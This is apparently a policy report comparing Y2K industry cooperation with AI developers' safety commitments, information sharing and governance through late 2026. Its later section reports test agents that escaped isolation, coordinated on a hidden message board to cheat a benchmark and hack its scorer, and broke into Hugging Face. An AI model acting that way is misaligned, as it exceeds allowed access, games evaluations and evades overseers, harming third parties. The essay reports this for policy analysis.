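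Thomas quotes a case in which a shared warning saved millions of dollars. On 31 December 1996, control software at an aluminium plant subtracted the number of days it had counted that year from 366. Because 1996 was a leap year, the answer was zero, which the program could not handle, and the plant shut down with damaged equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the failure in time to switch to manual control. A company can warn a sister plant more easily than a competitor, although Transocean failed to warn its own rig before the Macondo blowout.

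The working groups also formed the basis of a joint plan for the night of the rollover. The Council staffed an information centre with about 175 to 200 people, and each industry reported any incident that might change its status from green to yellow or red. Trade associations ran their own command centres, and many companies kept extra staff on site or prepared to operate by hand.

Cooperation between countries started later. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on the problem in December 1998, and Koskinen said that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. In June 1999, more than 170 sent delegates, and by then nearly all had begun serious national programmes. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the UN sponsored and the World Bank funded, helped them share what they learned.

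### A law to encourage sharing

Fear of lawsuits discouraged companies from sharing information. Morella (1998), whose House subcommittee had studied the problem for more than two years, told Congress that many companies had chosen not to discuss their position in public. She spoke roughly 450 days before the deadline, in support of the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), which became law on 19 October.

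The Act gave two kinds of protection. The first applied to written statements that a company labelled as Year 2000 readiness disclosures. If a pump manufacturer disclosed in such a statement that one of its controllers had failed a test, a customer suing over a breakdown could not use the statement to prove that the controller was faulty, but could use other evidence.

The second protection covered statements that turned out to be wrong. If the manufacturer had wrongly announced that the controller was safe, a customer suing over the announcement had to prove that it mattered and that the manufacturer had known it was false, meant to deceive, or been reckless about its accuracy. The proof had to be "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil courts usually apply. The manufacturer was therefore unlikely to be held liable for an honest mistake.

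The Act gave no immunity to a company whose product failed. Contracts remained in force, though there were some limits on using Y2K statements to reinterpret them, and regulators kept their powers. The Act also didn't cover advertising promises to consumers, and courts could disregard the first protection if a company had used a disclosure fraudulently.

The antitrust exemption, a possible precedent for the one AI developers have sought, was narrow and temporary. It applied to agreements made solely to correct or avoid Y2K failures, or to share information for that purpose. It excluded any agreement to boycott, divide up a market, or fix prices or output, and under the Act, courts had to interpret it narrowly. Rival banks could compare tests of the same payment software, but could not agree to stop buying from a supplier that refused to repair it.

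The exemption covered only conduct before 14 July 2001. Romano recommends such expiry dates for laws passed in a crisis, and this one was easy to choose because most of the danger would be over by then. According to the legal website FindLaw, Congress also considered much broader bills on liability and antitrust, but passed the one with the more modest goal.

There is little evidence that the Act increased sharing. In March 1998, the Senate committee found the amount of information in company reports "disappointingly low". In February 1999, four months after the Act passed, it still complained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that companies worried about their image were playing down real problems. IR Impact's *Countdown continues* (1999) described some progress in company reports, with few companies ignoring the problem completely and more giving timetables and costs.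 But the Act did not protect companies in securities lawsuits over statements they filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was pressing them to disclose more. Any improvement in those filings may have had little to do with the Act.

The committee's final report credited the Act with relieving some antitrust concerns and helping companies share information. But the committee's chairman had introduced the bill, and the report did not compare information sharing before and after the Act passed. In July 1999, Congress passed a second law to discourage frivolous Y2K lawsuits, which suggests that the first had not ended companies' fears.

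### What it cost and what went wrong

The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on Y2K, and the consulting firm Gartner put the figure at $150 billion to $225 billion. Thomas gives a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for it is poor. Some of the money bought new computers and software that companies would have needed within a few years anyway, so these totals overstate the cost of fixing the fault.

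Hundreds of failures came to light after the date change, most of them minor. The American health programme Medicare made $50 million in payments one day late. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for 100 years. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

The most serious failure Thomas describes was in Britain, where a computer system used by nine hospitals began to calculate pregnant women's dates of birth incorrectly. More than 150 women received the wrong test results, and some with a high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. Nobody recognised the problem until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

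Organisations had found more alarming faults in tests before 2000. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant to 31 December 1999, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. When a Swedish nuclear operator moved its clocks forward, the computers did not recognise the date, and they shut down the reactor. Britain's defence ministry discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

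Dangerous faults were rare in some kinds of equipment. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. Only 4 percent of those, or about three controllers, had a year 2000 problem. Kraft could not have known which three without checking, and a single failure could have forced it to stop a production line.

Experts greatly overestimated how many chips built into machinery would fail. In late 1998, they expected 2 to 3 percent to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 tests pointed to 0.001 percent. Thomas cites an estimate of 7 billion such systems worldwide in 1996, so the forecast would have fallen from at least 140 million failures to about 70,000.

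### Whether the money was wasted

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued in newspapers before 2000 that the danger was overstated. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had been wasted. He accepted that a few critical systems needed a thorough repair, but for everything else he favoured "fix on failure", which means repairing something only after it breaks.

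Quiggin pointed to places that had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, but neither suffered serious disruption. Many small businesses in the United States were also unprepared and had few reported problems. In surveys taken before the date change, over 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K failures, and hardly anyone outside the companies had noticed. The President's Council took this as a sign that most such problems were easy to fix. Quiggin inferred from this that companies could safely have waited.

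The defenders reply that the late starters benefited from the work of early starters, who had found the faults, pressed suppliers to correct their products and paid for the development of automatic repair tools. Thomas says that repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but eventually only a few pennies. The Senate committee adds that many countries did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, or turned their clocks back as a temporary fix. In an interview with the Office of International Information Programs (2000), Koskinen also argued that developing countries relied less on computers.

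Quiggin calls that last argument absurd when applied to a country as computerised as Italy. He also asks why Australia did not copy Italy if waiting was so cheap. That is a fair question about one country, but waiting would not have worked for all of them, since someone had to develop the tools and find the faults first. Also, nobody could have been sure in 1996 that repairs would become so cheap before the deadline.

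In 1999 Italy spent about $97 on Y2K for every telephone line in the country, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are only a rough guide to how many computers a country has, and the figures leave out earlier years, when the gap was probably wider. Still, they suggest that Italy did too much repair work for its experience to show what would have happened without any.

Quiggin's explanation for the overspending is more persuasive. A manager who recommended waiting would save the company some money if nothing happened, but would face blame and perhaps a lawsuit if a system failed. A manager who paid for a full repair could claim credit for a quiet New Year whether or not the repair had been needed. In most industries, managers struggle to justify spending to prevent an accident that has never happened, but with Y2K it was harder to justify not spending. Quiggin suggests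 that this pressure was strongest in English-speaking countries because their legal systems rely more on lawsuits.

A quiet New Year could not settle the dispute over how severe the danger had been, because both sides expected one. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the danger was equally likely to be severe or trivial, that repairs had a 95 percent chance of preventing serious trouble if it was severe, and that there would be no serious trouble if it was trivial. After a quiet New Year, this person would lower the probability that the danger had been severe only from 50 percent to about 49 percent. They would have learned much more from a systematic study of unrepaired systems.

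Such evidence is scarce. Companies and governments had no reason to report failures they could fix quietly, and 32 countries reported no incidents to the international centre although reliable news services had reported some. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000) records that American officials called the work a success on 2 January, before most offices had reopened. Australia's only official account of its programme was 17 pages long and did not weigh the costs against the benefits. Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years later, found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question and observed that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

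Both sides also had reputations to defend. Quiggin had taken a public position in advance, Thomas had led Y2K consulting at Deloitte & Touche, and the Senate committee was judging a programme it had promoted. The tests give good reason to think repairing banks' records, reactors and other critical systems was worthwhile. The case for checking every lift and office computer is much weaker. Governments could have cheaply learned more about whether those checks were needed by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems alone.

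### Why this problem was easier

Companies knew exactly when the main danger would arrive. The Australian Treasury pointed out at the time that knowing the date let them plan other ways to keep working, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. In Federal News Network's *Y2K offers lessons for cybersecurity* (2010), Koskinen said that Y2K had a specific timeline but "cybersecurity will be with us forever". Even so, politicians paid little attention to the fault until the late 1990s, although people in computing had talked about it since the 1980s. By then, Quiggin notes, it was too late to make every system safe at low cost.

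Engineers also knew what the fault was. They could set a computer's clock forward, see what broke, fix it and test again. Nuclear and oil companies could not melt down a reactor core or blow out a deepwater well to test their precautions.

Competition did little to discourage repairs. A company that put them off could spend the money on new products for a while, but it would lose that advantage in January 2000 if it couldn't send out bills or pay its staff. Revealing a fault might embarrass a company in front of its customers, but leaving the fault unrepaired would not help the company beat a rival. Most of the loss from a failure would fall on the company itself and its trading partners, so it had good reason to pay for repairs even if nobody else did.

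## AI developers' cooperation up to the summer of 2026

AI developers began to cooperate years before any AI disaster, though they have lacked the fixed deadline and simple tests that helped companies repair the year 2000 fault. They also disagree about which dangers are real, and a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. By June 2026 the leading American developers had a joint safety organisation, a confidential channel for warnings and a long list of promises to governments. Nearly all of this was voluntary, and a company could usually drop a promise without penalty.

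### Early promises

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind helped set it up, and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman called for new ways for companies to collaborate openly and hold themselves accountable in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016). McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016) lists the Partnership's goals as working out best practices, improving public understanding and providing a place for discussion. They did not include inspecting members. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes. The Partnership's own *Progress Through Partnership* is more positive, claiming that its first ten years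 have shown that companies can build AI responsibly if they work together.

OpenAI made a much bolder promise in its 2018 Charter. It would "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI, which was trying to build AGI itself, defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions.

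The idea has some merit, because a leader can slow down without losing its lead if its closest pursuer drops out. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to keep the company's incentives right. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), published *Our principles*, a new statement of what the company stood for, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-minded rival. In June the company's website still carried the Charter, including the clause, so it was unclear whether the promise stood.

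In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could lead developers to spend too little on safety even if all of them would prefer to spend more. In their account, companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, when everyone gains from cooperating and when everyone suffers if nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating.

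The assist clause did badly by these standards, since a company that stepped aside would lose almost everything if it had misjudged its rival. An agreement to share warnings does much better, because a company that sends a warning and gets nothing back has only wasted some time and perhaps embarrassed itself. Later events fit this analysis fairly well, since developers agreed to share warnings but weakened or abandoned promises that could have made them fall behind their competitors.

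### Commitments to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight promises to the White House. They agreed to have both their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangers before release, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone who obtained them could use to run the model. Other promises covered labelling AI-made content, reporting what models could and could not do, and helping outsiders report flaws. Nine more companies signed over the next year. The government set no penalties for breaking the promises and appointed nobody to check whether companies kept them.

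Sixteen companies signed a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and developers from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining which risks it considered intolerable and how it would test for them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its threshold. Again, the companies chose the thresholds themselves, and no inspector would check whether they had crossed them.

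The deadline had some effect. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford reported from the Paris summit that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had just published frameworks, and that Google DeepMind had updated its own. He argued that such commitments are useful even without enforcement because they let governments see which practices work before writing them into law. If a harmed customer sues for negligence, a court may also compare the company's conduct with what other developers normally do, so a practice that most companies adopt voluntarily can become hard for the rest to ignore.

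Wildeford also pointed out how easily a company can change its mind. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and world politics. Wildeford allowed that Google may have had good reasons. Flexibility is part of the appeal of voluntary commitments, but it makes them a poor safeguard when a company's interests change.

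In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined how well 16 companies had kept their promises to the White House. They turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

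A company with good security can still score low on it, because this method gives no credit for unpublished work and companies have reasons not to publish details that would help a thief. But the public has no other way to tell whether companies kept the promise. The 1992 survey of Responsible Care plants had the same problem.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored only 52 percent. Few companies gave a number for how much risk they would accept, or said how capable a model would have to become before they paused development. The scores cover only the written frameworks, so a company could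 follow a weak framework perfectly and still score badly. Without clear thresholds, though, it is hard to show that a company has broken the promise it made in Seoul.

California has since turned part of this into law. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. But each company writes its own framework and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

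### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum five days after making their promises to the White House. Amazon and Meta joined later, but xAI was not a member. Members must show that they can develop or deploy the most capable models, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute.

The Forum brings the companies' specialists together to agree on good practice. In 2025, for example, it described an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities should lead to further tests or stronger safeguards. It also manages a $12 million research fund from its founding members and philanthropists. The fund's first two rounds gave about $9.2 million to 23 recipients. One project funded in these rounds produced a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus experiments.

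According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), its revenue was $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in fiscal year 2025. The oil companies that built capping equipment after Deepwater Horizon committed $1 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because capping equipment costs more than meetings and AI developers also pay for their own safety work. Still, $3 million would not pay for anything like the inspections that INPO, the nuclear utilities' institute, carries out.

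All six board members listed in the report work for member companies, so no outsider can outvote the firms. In one respect the Forum is more independent than the offshore industry's safety centre, which is part of an oil lobbying group. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole (2026), told Congress that the Forum has a policy against lobbying. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Mark Thomas (2026), a Harvard law student, writes that the Forum lacks the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight that, in his view, separate a supervised self-regulatory organisation from a voluntary club.

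### What members tell one another

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what companies could share and how to protect the companies legally. Under an earlier, simpler arrangement, the Forum had alerted researchers at other companies when Anthropic published jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) or OpenAI published a report on misuse.

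The agreement lets members share three kinds of information. The first is about weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks and the deliberate corruption of training data. The second is about people trying to break into members' models or manipulate them. The third is about "capabilities of concern", which are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting on its own.

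Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards, watching for misuse and preparing for incidents. If Microsoft discovered a sequence of questions that led its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it could send the questions to Anthropic, which could try them on its own model and train it to refuse. Anthropic would not be allowed to use them to improve its model as a biology assistant for paying customers.

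The agreement's narrow scope protects trade secrets and helps the companies comply with antitrust law. It does not cover when companies should release their models, or the more ordinary harms of AI, for which other channels exist. At first it was also closed to everyone outside the Forum, including governments, university researchers and developers such as xAI. Members may share information but are not required to, so a company can withhold an embarrassing finding.

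In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security weaknesses, and that this had helped make their models safer. They had also used the channel to prepare guidance and test data for questions about biology and hacking that could be asked for harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. It did not say how many warnings members had shared or give an example of a harm they had prevented, so outsiders cannot check the results. NASA, by contrast, publishes pilots' near-miss reports with the names removed.

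The Frontier Model Forum also argues that governments should not demand a formal report of every near miss, because developers would share fewer warnings with each other if doing so could create a duty to report them to a regulator. Pilots had a similar worry before NASA took over their reports, but even afterwards the FAA could still find violations in other ways. AI companies asking for a voluntary channel without strong reporting duties may be right that such duties would make developers less candid, but the companies would also benefit from less scrutiny.

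Legal uncertainty may still discourage sharing. In June 2026, Meserole asked Congress to clarify what companies could share under antitrust and export control law, and whether information they gave the government voluntarily might become public. The antitrust exemption for Y2K is a precedent, though there is little evidence that it helped.

Emergency planning is less advanced. The May 2026 brief says that the affected company's staff should mainly lead the response, with outside help if necessary. The Frontier Model Forum recommends writing plans and making contacts beforehand, because rules will be hard to revise once a major incident forces companies to decide under pressure. Two months after the brief, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

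### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising to pause training or hold back a model if the model's abilities became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Other developers later published similar policies, and the Seoul commitments spread the idea across the industry.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy the promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mark Thomas quotes its explanation that, with AI advancing so fast, it saw little sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI had similarly said in 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released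 a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic paused and a less careful company took the lead, the public might end up in more danger, and Anthropic would have less money and influence to reduce it. Russell makes the same point about investors, who he thinks would fire a chief executive for holding back a model until researchers knew how to control it. Thomas also blames competition more than Anthropic.

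The old pledge was most useful in the circumstances the new policy excludes. A company far ahead of its rivals can pause without losing its lead and needs no pledge to persuade it. When rivals are close, a pause could put the company behind, and the temptation to skip precautions is greatest. Anthropic wrote the rule, judged its own compliance and then changed the rule without anyone forcing it to. Wildeford had described this weakness a year earlier.

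Russell has said that the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else did. He describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do. If Amodei and Hassabis meant what they said, their problem is slightly different and easier to solve, because they would prefer a general pause to racing but don't want to be the only ones who stop.

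Trust matters a great deal, even among companies that want to cooperate. If six developers agree to pause and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, each company faces only a 59 percent chance that the other five will all comply. Monitoring that raised each company's reliability to 99 percent would raise that chance to 95 percent. No such monitoring existed in early 2026, and a single large developer that preferred to race could have defeated a pause agreement anyway.

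### Early access for defenders

Developers prepared somewhat better for attacks on computer systems. They had plenty of warning that AI would become good at hacking. Meserole recounts that in 2024 an AI agent found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. By late spring 2025, researchers at Berkeley had used AI models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in publicly available software, and Google reported about 20 more that summer. Meserole told Congress that the abilities of the 2026 models followed this trend and should not have surprised anyone.

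In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security specialists more use of its models' hacking abilities. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a well-known hacking test. Anthropic let only selected organisations use the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Both programmes were meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

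This cooperation was proactive, like building a capping stack before a blowout. But each developer worked mainly with the people who protect software and did not have to agree on a common rule with the other developers, which made the cooperation easier to start. A company could choose its own partners, improve its reputation with important customers and avoid the antitrust questions that a joint decision to withhold models might raise.

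The head start may not last long enough or reach the organisations that need it most. A large software company can assign a team to newly discovered flaws, but Meserole warned that small water utilities, hospitals and local governments often have weak defences and little money. He also described how rivals copy a model by training another on its answers. The copy gains many of the original's abilities without its safeguards, and if someone releases it openly, no developer can restrict who uses it.

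### Waiting for a Chernobyl

In Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, recounts a private conversation with an AI chief executive who did not expect governments to step in until there had been "a Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive thought this was the best case, and the alternative was that governments would do nothing until a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. Russell made a similar point earlier in 2026, in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

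The story is second-hand, Russell has not named the executive, and the remark supports his campaign for stricter regulation. Gilman goes further in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, writing that "the industry's own leadership" has concluded that regulation will probably require mass deaths. One executive's private forecast does not establish that, nor does it show that the executive wanted a disaster. The forecast was also about what governments would do, and developers could agree on many precautions without them.

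On a podcast, Gilman asked Russell what a "Chernobyl-scale" AI disaster might look like. Russell suggested a cyberattack that shut down a national power grid or froze a country's financial system for weeks, with many of the deaths among people who depended on hospitals and deliveries of medicine. He also mentioned an engineered disease. By his figures, Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost roughly $1 trillion in today's money, while Covid killed 20 million and cost $16 trillion. Estimates of Chernobyl's long-term death toll vary widely, but the comparison shows that disasters described as "Chernobyl-scale" could differ greatly in the harm they do.

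In June 2026 the American government did intervene without waiting for deaths. Gilman writes that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model, Fable 5, three days after its release because tests had revealed alarming hacking abilities. Russell told him that the White House had also begun talking to developers about regulation like that for medicines, which Russell thought would have been unthinkable six months earlier. The order is only limited evidence against the executive's prediction, because it applied to one company's models and the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later.

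## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the industry's response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps with little supervision. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. The known damage was small, but the leading developers responded with a series of voluntary commitments. By early December they had offered to let outside evaluators into their offices, planned a standards body, and signed agreements with the White House and several other governments.

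### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had relaxed their usual safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks got past the controls meant to isolate them, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then attacked Hugging Face in search of solutions. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release accounted for most of the activity.

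OpenAI published these findings on 26 August. The same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account based on six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

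The agents' written reasoning suggests that many joined the attack because they had already obtained an answer by cheating and expected the scoring software to reject it. They tried to find out how the scoring worked so they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the software did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and copied some private test data into a public collection. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted them. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

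OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at the week of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned repairs. METR took no payment, and OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but not of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

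METR now wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether a developer's fixes would work. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. American aviation already has something similar. The NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's invitation, and it decides which questions to ask.

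### Warnings that did not reach the right people

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and it admitted this publicly the next day. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) shared preliminary findings so that other organisations could judge what such models were now able to do.

The disclosure was quick, but the trouble had started on 12 May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to wipe the agents' message board, but the tests resumed and the agents soon had a new board. The attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks after the team first noticed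 the activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Transocean made a similar mistake before the Macondo blowout. Some of its staff had written down the danger but apparently never told the crew.

The warning could also have helped other developers. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers models that can act dangerously on their own, so OpenAI could have described the May sightings in confidence to rivals who are fellow members. It had no duty to share them, and the Forum does not publish what its members share.

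Such a warning might prevent escapes at other companies. As an invented example, suppose six developers run similar tests, and each has a 5 percent chance every month that its agents escape. If each developer repairs its tests only after its own agents escape, the six will average about 1.6 escapes between them over six months. If they all repair their tests by the end of the month in which the first escape happens, the average falls to just under one.

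Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It is unclear when Anthropic's staff found out, so they may have had nothing to share in the spring.

Another incident took much longer to become public. In June an OpenAI agent opened public and non-public files connected with an old data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that Australians learned of it only in late September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The Australian government called the disclosure of the Medicare incident inadequate and ordered a review, which made 18 recommendations. One was to consider compulsory deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs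 from what the developer intended.

The review also recommended exploring protection for people who report incidents and near misses. Pilots were willing to report their own mistakes partly because the FAA could not use the reports against them. But the law firm Piper Alderman's analysis, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the government's plan for a new law did not mention limits on how officials could use what companies reported.

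### Pauses, and a plan to slow down

OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed some of its training. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), for two weeks it paused the training that prepares models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused much of its work with its most capable models after another agent in training got round internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported.

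These pauses were more than gestures, because they gave rivals time to catch up. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. The biologists who halted their experiments in 1974 stopped together, knowing that a meeting early the next year would decide how to proceed.

On 27 August, the day after the two reports, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter about AI-driven cyberattacks. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) describes the letter as a call for governments and technology companies to act immediately.

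Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, which the Associated Press described in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). First, developers would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. Second, leading developers would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from the US and other democratic governments.

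The third step was for those governments to negotiate with authoritarian ones, including China's. Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a "speed limit" for AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

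Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. The second step is a pacing agreement, in which developers would slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis joined Altman in supporting a slowdown, but none of the three has signed an agreement that sets a limit.

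Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had predicted roughly this in 2019, when they argued that companies cooperate more readily if they lose little by going first. A developer that admits evaluators takes on a small expense and risks some embarrassment, while one that slows down alone may lose its customers. Admitting evaluators could still achieve a lot, but a company can later ask them to leave, just as Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause only seven months earlier. Much depends on whether the evaluators can publish what they find without the company's permission.

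The Hugging Face incident was only one reason for the change of mood. The Associated Press also linked the executives' agreement to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI threatened humanity. It noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had been preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026. Investors usually want fast growth, so plans for a slowdown will be harder to keep once the companies go public.

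### A standards authority without a regulator

According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, had proposed in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before their release. Industry would provide most of the money. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

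CNA dates the proposal only to July, so it may have come before OpenAI's disclosure on the 21st. If it did, the incident helped an existing idea gain support, much as the elixir deaths of 1937 helped a drug bill that reformers had wanted since 1933.

By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were designing a body of this kind, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It does not seem to have opened by early December, so claims that it is already running appear premature.

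*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) summarises The Information's report in more detail. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting accidents and security breaches. It would also certify auditors and spell out how developers should keep the promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. A centre in the Commerce Department already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

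The Authority would decide which models are advanced enough to need an assessment. The planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or most developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter. This could become a serious gap because, as with synthetic DNA, an attacker needs only one source outside the scheme. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

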